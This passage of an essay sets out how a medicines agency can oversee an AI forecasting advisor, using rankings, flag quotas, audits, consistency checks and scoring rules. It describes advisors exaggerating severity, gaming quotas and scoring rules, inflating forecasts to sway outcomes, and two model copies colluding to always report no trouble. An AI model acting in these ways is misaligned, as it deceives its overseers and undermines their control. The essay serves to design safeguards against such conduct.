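The agency should insist on a complete ranking, because an advisor can get it to act on more shortages by leaving the ranking incomplete. Suppose the agency acts only on shortages it expects to cost more than €60 million. If the advisor ranks all three shortages, the agency expects them to cost €25, €50 and €75 million and acts on one. If the advisor says only that two of them are worse than the third, the agency expects each of those two to cost €62.5 million and acts on both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give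 a similar example, in which a professor gets two students hired instead of one by not saying which is better. They suggest that this may be why some elite colleges inflate grades.

### When a ranking fails

The argument works only if the advisor and the agency agree that the more serious problem deserves the stronger response. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the items look alike beforehand and that the advisor has no favorite. Small departures from these assumptions do little harm, since the agency can allow for a known preference. Large ones can make the ranking worthless, and the more the advisor exaggerates in general, the less favoritism it takes to do so. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, with a bias of half the scale, a ranking of two items stays informative unless the advisor cares at least three times as much about one as about the other. When the bias equals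 the whole scale, that limit falls to five thirds.

Such favoritism does not distort the advisor's ranking of items it has equal reason to favor. If the company behind the advisor has a contract with one drug maker, the agency can still use the advisor's ranking of other drug makers' products.

The agency's existing beliefs can also distort the advisor's ranking. If officials will act on the antibiotic whatever the advisor says, an advisor that wants action on both the antibiotic and another product may rank the other product first. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor who is similarly tempted to rank a weaker candidate first, knowing that the stronger one will do well in the interview anyway.

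A ranking also doesn't show how serious the shortages are in absolute terms. If a new epidemic doubles the harm from every shortage, the order stays the same, and in a quiet month a trivial shortage still ranks first.

The most troubling AI advisor is one that cares only about the total attention it receives. It has no reason either to lie about the order or to get it right. Under Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem, such indifference is enough for an honest ranking. Wolitzky questions whether the result is robust, since any slight preference between the products could decide the order. That doubt seems well founded if training rewarded the advisor only for attention. The agency should therefore not rely on the ranking format by itself, and should later check whether the order was right.

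### A limit on urgent flags

Ranking makes claims of importance compete with each other, and a quota does the same across many decisions. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) begins with two people voting on a proposal that each may favor or oppose, mildly or strongly. If strong feelings break ties, both voters will claim to have them. But if there are two proposals and each voter may claim strong feelings about only one, voters have a reason to say truthfully which one they care about more.

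They extend this to any number of similar decisions by requiring each person's claims to match the known frequencies. If a quarter of cases are of the strongest kind, a person must make the strongest claim in exactly a quarter of cases. They prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, people do best by being as truthful as this requirement allows, and the share of wrong decisions goes to zero. The proof requires that the cases be independent and that no other decision rule be better for everyone on average.

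Suppose the medicine agency's advisor issues 20 warnings a month, and in the past about one in ten has been a true emergency. The agency therefore lets the advisor flag two warnings a month as urgent. An advisor that wants all 20 treated as urgent can still flag only two, so it does best to flag the two worst cases.

Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study an overseer who knows neither what the advisor wants nor what evidence it could supply. The advisor shares the overseer's goals but also cares how often the overseer takes each action, whatever the facts, so it may want too many alarms or too few. The overseer commits to a decision rule, and the advisor then chooses what evidence to provide.

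If an overseer always does what the evidence favors, the advisor can hold back evidence to get the action it likes. In the worst case, the overseer then gets no benefit from the information. A quota fixes how often the overseer takes each action, so the advisor's preference about frequency no longer affects what evidence it supplies. The advisor then does best by supplying the evidence that helps the overseer pick the right cases, though the overseer must sometimes take the wrong action to meet the quota. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no rule, including a compromise between these two, beats the best quota in the worst case. With two possible actions, the best quota makes the worst loss from acting too seldom equal the worst loss from acting too often.

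One example of a suitable advisor is an AI agent whose training rewarded the style of its output regardless of the facts. The result is less useful when the advisor's preference depends on the facts, as with an auditor who gains from uncovering one kind of wrongdoing. A quota is still optimal in that case, but the overseer should choose it using only the evidence the advisor is certain to have. If the advisor might have no evidence, the overseer should do whatever looked best before the advisor spoke.

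The quota in this theorem limits what the overseer does, which is stricter than limiting what the advisor may say. If officials also rush to deal with unflagged warnings that sound alarming, the advisor can get around the quota by choosing more alarming words.

### Months with too many emergencies

A quota fails when the number of true emergencies differs from the number of flags. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calls this the basic difficulty with such rules. Even if the long-run rate is exactly one in ten and the cases are independent, more than two of the 20 warnings will be emergencies in about 32% of months. In about 39% of months, fewer than two will be, and an honest advisor with two flags a month would leave at least one flag unused. Over time, that advisor would have to leave about 26% of emergencies unflagged.

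Suppose a factory fire causes five emergencies in one month, each of which will cost the agency €20 million unless it buys a €4 million contract. If the agency acts only on flags, it misses three emergencies, which costs it €48 million more than buying the three contracts would have.

One wrong label can also cause another. If the advisor sorts cases into "urgent", "soon" and "routine", with a quota for each, an urgent case that exceeds its quota has to go under "soon", which pushes a "soon" case into "routine". Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the number of wrong labels stays in proportion to the error in the quota. In their example, a regulator limits how often a doctor with many patients may prescribe each of three drugs, and underestimates the need for one of them by one percentage point. Fewer than 2% of patients then get the wrong drug. If the quota is right and the doctor has 200 patients,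 chance variation makes at most 10% of prescriptions wrong on average.

Limiting flags by year instead of by month helps. An advisor with 24 flags to use at any time in the year would miss about 8% of emergencies instead of 26%. But an exaggerating advisor might use them all by March, and neither a monthly nor a yearly limit allows enough flags when a crisis makes many cases urgent at once.

The agency therefore needs an exception rule. The safest kind depends on facts the advisor doesn't control. For example, the agency could double the number of flags whenever its own stock records show more than ten essential medicines with under four weeks' supply.

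A second exception could let the advisor borrow from its future flags. It may raise an extra flag at any time, and a pharmacist with no connection to the advisor then reviews the case. If the pharmacist agrees that the case was urgent, the advisor loses no future flags. Otherwise it loses two. An advisor that only wants to raise as many flags as possible gains one if it is right and loses one overall if it is wrong, so it should borrow only when it thinks the pharmacist is more likely than not to agree. This suggestion is unproven. It weakens the fixed total on which the theorems depend, and it won't deter an advisor that the agency is about to replace.

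### How AI systems rate severity

AI systems can make things seem more or less serious than they are. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied what happens after a medical record overstates a danger. They had one language model add an unsupported possible diagnosis to each of 300 hospital admission records. Another model then summarised the patient's stay.

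The main summarising model repeated the planted diagnosis in about 25% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in about 16% when it does not. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 6% to 31% for related conditions and from 2.5% to 24% for unrelated ones. The models almost always kept a qualifier such as "possible" and hardly ever stated the diagnosis as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality showed no difference.

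A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unjustified. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The sample is small, and because the researchers planted the errors, the study doesn't measure how often AI systems overstate a danger unprompted. It does show how an overseer could mistake a repeated, inflated claim for independent support. If the advisor writes "possible national shortage" in the agency's file in January, another AI system that summarises the file in March may repeat it. The agency should label claims that came from an AI and count each one only once.

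Underrating importance may be just as serious as overrating it. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. The assistant read descriptions of medical emergencies such as respiratory failure and rated up to 52% of them as less urgent than they were.

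Their own experiment suggests one reason severity ratings go wrong. They gave four language models the details of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. They also told the models how bad it was to miss a future case compared with raising a false alarm, ranging from 20 times as bad to one-twentieth as bad. A model that used this information properly would rate more patients as high risk when misses were worse, and fewer when false alarms were worse.

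The models' internal activity separated patients who developed diabetes from those who didn't about as well as conventional statistical methods. Given one patient of each kind, it assigned the higher risk to the one who developed diabetes about 83% of the time. It also contained information about which error was worse. But the models seldom combined this information with the risk correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues tried three wordings on each of the four models, and only two of the twelve combinations responded in the right direction and the right order. A larger number often pushed the answer the same way regardless of which error it made worse.

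These were fairly small models from 2024, so current systems may do much better. Still, the result supports keeping the two judgements separate. An advisor may be good at telling which suppliers are at risk but poor at adjusting its warnings to the cost of a mistake. The agency can make that adjustment itself with one multiplication.

None of this shows whether the agency's own advisor overrates or underrates the severity of medicine shortages. To check, the agency can have pharmacists rate the severity of 50 past shortages without seeing the advisor's ratings. It should compare how the two sets of ratings order the shortages as well as how high they are on average. An advisor that rates everything 30% too high is still useful for ranking if it puts the shortages in the right order, but not if only its average is right.

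### A procedure for the agency

The agency should estimate how much harm a shortage of each medicine would do before it asks for any forecast. Its pharmacists record how many patients use the medicine, how many weeks of stock the hospitals hold and how quickly another maker could fill the orders, and base the estimate on these figures. The agency then uses the estimate to weight the forecast in the advisor's score. The advisor may argue for a higher estimate, but only by citing a fact that someone can check. If it says that a supplier's failure would leave every hospital without antibiotics, a pharmacist can telephone the other two makers that afternoon, without waiting to see whether the supplier fails.

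Each month the advisor gives a probability for every supplier on the list. In a separate answer, it ranks the medicines by how much harm a shortage would do if it happened, with no ties. The ranking leaves out probability because otherwise an advisor could defend any order by saying it had factored in likelihood. The agency compares the ranking with its own estimates of harm and looks into the largest disagreements.

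The advisor must then assign both of its urgent flags. An upper limit alone would restrain an advisor that exaggerates, but an advisor that underrates emergencies could leave its flags unused. The requirement makes either kind of advisor name the worst cases. Officials have to remember that a flag means "among the worst two this month", which in a quiet month may not be very bad.

With each flag, the advisor states the expected impact in numbers, such as 4,000 patients without their usual antibiotic for three weeks. When a supplier fails, an auditor compares those numbers with what happened. If a standby contract prevented the shortage, the number of packs the second maker delivered shows how large the shortage would have been. Looking only at failures would be misleading for checking probabilities, but it is fair here because the advisor's claim was about what would happen if the supplier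 failed.

The auditor should divide claimed impact by actual impact for each case and take the median, since one huge shortage can dominate a total. If the median is 2.5, the advisor has been overstating impact. To check the ranking, the auditor can count how often the advisor put the more harmful failure higher across all pairs of failures, and compare the result with the half that guessing would get right.

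The audit must also cover unflagged cases, because otherwise it will detect only exaggeration, not underrating. With only a few failures a year, measuring either error well will take several years. The checks on individual facts will produce evidence much sooner, and the agency can treat a second invented fact about the stakes as severely as a second invented regulator's notice.

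## Acting on a claim that cannot yet be checked

An auditor may need years to show that an advisor exaggerates, but the agency has to decide this month whether to protect itself against an antibiotic shortage. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, describe the rule behind the agency's break-even probabilities, often called the cost-loss rule:

act if probability of the loss > cost of acting / loss that acting avoids

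A reserve stock that costs €1 million and avoids a €20 million loss is worth buying if the probability of failure is above 5%. After the advisor's warning, that probability was 28%, which is high enough to justify the stock even though the same warning lowered trust in the advisor to 0.46. It is also high enough to justify the €4 million standby contract, which the analysts' 10% estimate alone would not be.

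The rule includes only the loss that acting avoids. If the reserve runs out early in the shortage and prevents only €5 million in losses, its threshold is 20%.

### When the advisor supplies both numbers

An advisor that estimates both the probability and the size of a loss can justify almost any expense. Suppose it tells an agency that there is a 0.5% chance that contamination will close a factory, and that the closure would cost €1 billion. A €4 million contract then breaks even at a probability of 0.4%, so the agency should apparently buy it. The agency could hardly ever tell from outcomes that the advisor was wrong. If the advisor made 100 such claims and none came true, its Brier penalties would total only 0.0025, while the agency would have spent €400 million. Even if every 0.5% estimate were accurate, there would be a 61% chance of no closures.

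Using the pharmacists' own estimate of harm guards against this. If they estimate that the closure would cost €50 million, the threshold rises to 8% and the claim no longer justifies the contract. Limiting the number of urgent flags also helps.

A cheap step that the agency can undo is often better than buying or refusing. Suppose the agency can pay the second maker €200,000 to hold its offer of a €4 million contract open for a month, and uses that month to consult a second source, independent of the advisor and just as reliable. There is a 38% chance that this source also warns of a failure, in which case the agency buys. If it doesn't, the probability of failure falls back to 10% and the agency lets the offer lapse. If the supplier doesn't fail during the month, this plan costs about €3.0 million on average, including the remaining risk of a shortage, compared with €4 million for buying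 at once and about €5.7 million for doing nothing.

A cap on the spending that one forecast can trigger protects the agency from an untested advisor as well as a dishonest one, because the starting trust of 0.70 is a guess. With a starting trust of 0.20, the same warning would have raised the probability of failure only to 13%, and the contract would not have been worth buying. The cap might be €1 million a year on measures that the reference forecast alone would not justify. The reserve stock would not count towards it, but the €4 million contract would need independent support. If the 28% estimate is right, refusing the contract because of the cap would cost the agency about €1.7 million on average.

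### False alarms

Most of the warnings that the agency is right to act on will be false alarms. If each supplier has a 28% chance of failing, ten contracts cost €40 million and avoid losses of about €57 million on average, even though about seven of the ten suppliers survive. There is roughly a one in five chance that the first five suppliers all survive, and officials who have paid for five unnecessary contracts may ignore the sixth warning.

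Researchers call this the cry wolf effect and have studied it mostly with weather warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each day whether to salt a town's roads. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives the details. The 354 students paid $1,000 to salt and $5,000 if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile above a 20% chance of freezing, the same threshold as for the agency's €4 million contract. Students followed the advice less often and earned less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, and a slight cut in false alarms made no significant difference. Showing the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false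 alarms.

Bolton and Katok found the same advantage for probabilities. Their students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens, most students habitually took the risk, so a warning had to change their minds. Students who saw the probability bought protection in 88% of the rounds in which they should have, compared with 62% of those who saw only a recommendation. False alarms weakened the response in both groups, but more among students who saw only a recommendation. Explaining how the recommendation worked did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

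Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) notes that much earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such "cry wolf" effect. About 74% of US tornado warnings in the preceding five years had been false alarms. In the paper's own survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although a county's actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. The paper also cites work by Simmons and Sutter as linking high false-alarm rates to 29 to 40% more casualties. Their *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States, which differ in other ways, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. Victoria University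 of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not reduce response when people understand the basis for the warning.

The warning itself should therefore show the 28% probability, so that the agency's officials know before they buy the first contract that about seven in ten such purchases will prove unnecessary. The agency would lose money if it raised the threshold to avoid the embarrassment of those purchases.

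### What a second source adds

A warning from a second source is much stronger evidence if that source is independent of the first. The advisor is right 90% of the time if it is reliable and 50% of the time if it is not. The agency's trust in it is 0.70, so the agency expects it to be right 78% of the time, and its warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. An independent second warning of the same quality multiplies the odds of failure by 3.5 again, which raises the probability of failure from 28% to 58%. Trust in the first advisor also recovers, from 0.46 to 0.60.

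If the second source is a copy of the first, its warning adds nothing and the probability stays at 28%. Most pairs of AI systems fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems make the same false claim. If both have an error rate of *e* and their errors have correlation *c*, it becomes

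rate of shared false alarms = *e*² + *c* × *e*(1 − *e*)

The table applies this with *e* at 22%.

| Correlation between errors | Surviving suppliers that both sources warn about | Probability of failure after both warn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.8% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 13.4% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 17.7% | 32% |
| 1 (copy) | 22.0% | 28% |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit, and language models' errors are often more correlated than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)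 also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation]

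The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84% right on a test of legal knowledge, while the best single model got 91%.

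Agreement between models is more informative on some subjects than on others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. In four of those six cases, the models had all adopted the same misleading convention or assumption.

The evidence on forecasting supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how similar the models' reasoning was, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two unrelated forecasters who both gave roughly 50% on every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

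*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) measured what each model contributed to a team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. On a scale where answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. The sample is small and the exact figures are uncertain. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), formulas that learned how to weight the forecasts of 15 models were more accurate than any single model, though the models remained less accurate than a prediction market.

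Buying the second system from another company may help less than the agency expects. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another, because that share also depends on each model's own error rate.

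A source with different evidence is a better choice than a second AI system given the same news. A freight company can say whether the supplier's ingredients are still arriving, and a bank may know whether the supplier is paying its debts. If the agency does use a second AI system, it should count how often, on settled questions, that system raised a false alarm when the first one did.

### Claims that fall due in years

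Suppose the advisor gives a 60% chance that half the makers of the antibiotic will have stopped production by 2036, while the analysts give it 10%. Nobody can score the claim for a decade, so the agency needs another way to test whether the advisor knows anything.

The best available test is a nearer-term prediction that follows from the same view. If a collapse is coming, the chance that at least two makers announce a plant closure within a year might be 50%, compared with 20% otherwise. An agency that currently gives the claim 28% would move to about 50% if the closures happen and about 20% if they don't. Analysts should estimate both conditional probabilities beforehand, because an advisor could otherwise pick a sign that everyone expects anyway and claim it as confirmation. Choosing informative signs is a skill, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes testing it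 by how well forecasters predict each other's judgements of which questions are informative. Near-term tests can still mislead, because two unrelated fires could cause the closures, and a collapse that begins in 2033 may give no sign now.

Consistency checks give an answer the same day. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out logical relations that a forecaster's probabilities should satisfy:

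- **Negation:** the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same claim get the same probability.
- **Consequence:** if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable.
- **And/or:** the probabilities of two claims add up to the probability that both are true plus the probability that at least one is.

Suppose the advisor says in one session that the collapse has a 60% chance of happening, and in another that it has a 55% chance of not happening. These probabilities should total 100%, not 115%. Lowering each by 7.5 points would reduce their combined Brier penalty by 0.011 whether or not the collapse happens, so the agency knows today that the advisor has made a mistake. The same would be true if the advisor gave a 60% chance of a collapse by 2036 and a 50% chance of one by 2040, since any collapse by 2036 is also a collapse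 by 2040.

Passing these checks is weak evidence of knowledge. An advisor that gives the collapse a 99% chance of happening and a 1% chance of not happening is consistent, and a developer can train a system to be consistent without teaching it anything about drug makers. Gorbett and colleagues looked for cases where each of two models accepted both a claim and its opposite. Depending on the method and the data, such contradictions exposed between 5% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the rest, at least one model made its mistake consistently, so the check could not reveal that both were wrong.

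The agency can also use reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers could be checked. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group.

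For bold predictions, however, reciprocal scoring penalises an advisor for knowing something the others don't, just as scoring advisors against their most accurate peers does.

Peer prediction can reward an advisor for reporting surprising evidence. Suppose two independent advisors each report whether they have found signs of trouble at a supplier, with the same accuracy as in the earlier examples. An advisor that has found signs should expect a 38% chance that the other will report them, and one that has found none should expect a 24% chance. The agency treats each report as the corresponding forecast and grades it against what the other advisor reports. An advisor that has found signs then does best by reporting them, even though it expects the other to disagree.

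However, advisors can score even better by agreeing to always report no trouble. Each then gets a Brier penalty of about 0.06, compared with 0.20 if both are honest. Two copies of one model could end up doing this without communicating. The agency also needs to know how the advisors' evidence is related, which it can learn only from questions with known outcomes. It should therefore give most weight to predictions that can be checked sooner, and use consistency checks mainly to catch careless advisors.

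### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption fails if banks read the advisor's forecast and stop lending to the supplier.

Suppose the supplier's chance of failing is 30% plus half of whatever probability the advisor publishes. A forecast of 60% is then accurate, because publishing it makes the chance 60%, but a different forecast would get a better expected score.

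| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The advisor does best by saying 100%. That forecast is 20 points too high, and it makes the supplier more likely to fail than an honest forecast would. Exaggerating helps the advisor because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, no strictly proper scoring rule always gives the best score to an accurate forecast. There can also be several accurate forecasts. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's prediction of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announced 10%, 60% or 90%, the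 chance of a run would match the forecast. Under the Brier score, however, the AI does best by announcing 100%, which makes the chance of a run about 95%.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as the overseer wants, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule is impractical, because it must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In their simulations of forecasts over five outcomes under the Brier score, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

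One suggestion is to train the system to match the probabilities that its last forecast produced, while treating those probabilities as fixed. The system then gets no credit for making outcomes easier to predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes combining scores with audits. A simpler partial remedy is for the medicine agency to keep the forecast confidential so that lenders can't react to it.

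### Scoring a warning that the agency heeded

Many of the agency's reactions to the forecast don't affect whether the predicted event happens. For example, a reserve stock protects patients without changing the supplier's risk of insolvency. The agency can therefore score the insolvency forecast as usual, whether or not a shortage follows.

Paying the supplier's invoices early, by contrast, changes the chance that the supplier fails. Suppose the agency does this whenever the forecast is 20% or more, and that it cuts the chance of failure from 60% to 15%. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast of 20% or more lowers the chance to 15%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. An advisor that says 60% scores 0.20 Brier points worse on average than the analysts, who say 10%, because its warning led the agency to make failure less likely. The advisor would get its best expected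 score by saying exactly 20%.

The remedy is for the agency to ask for two forecasts before it decides, such as 60% if it does nothing and 15% if it pays early. If it then pays, it can score only the 15% forecast. An advisor biased toward paying early could therefore raise the forecast for doing nothing to 90%, because the agency won't score that forecast once it has paid.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that the decision maker sometimes choose at random. The agency could use a lottery to withhold early payment from one supplier in five, and multiply the advisor's scores by five in those cases and by 1.25 in the others. Raising the "do nothing" forecast from 60% to 90% would then lower the advisor's score by 0.09 points on average, as it would if the agency always did nothing. The weights also remove any reason for the advisor to steer the agency towards whichever action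 is easier to predict. The lottery is acceptable only where a reserve stock already protects patients and early payment is worth little more than it costs.

If the agency asked for only one forecast and then changed the outcome, it should mark the question void. Counting the supplier's survival as a false alarm would penalize the advisor for a useful warning, and counting it as a rescue would let an advisor build a perfect record by warning about healthy suppliers.
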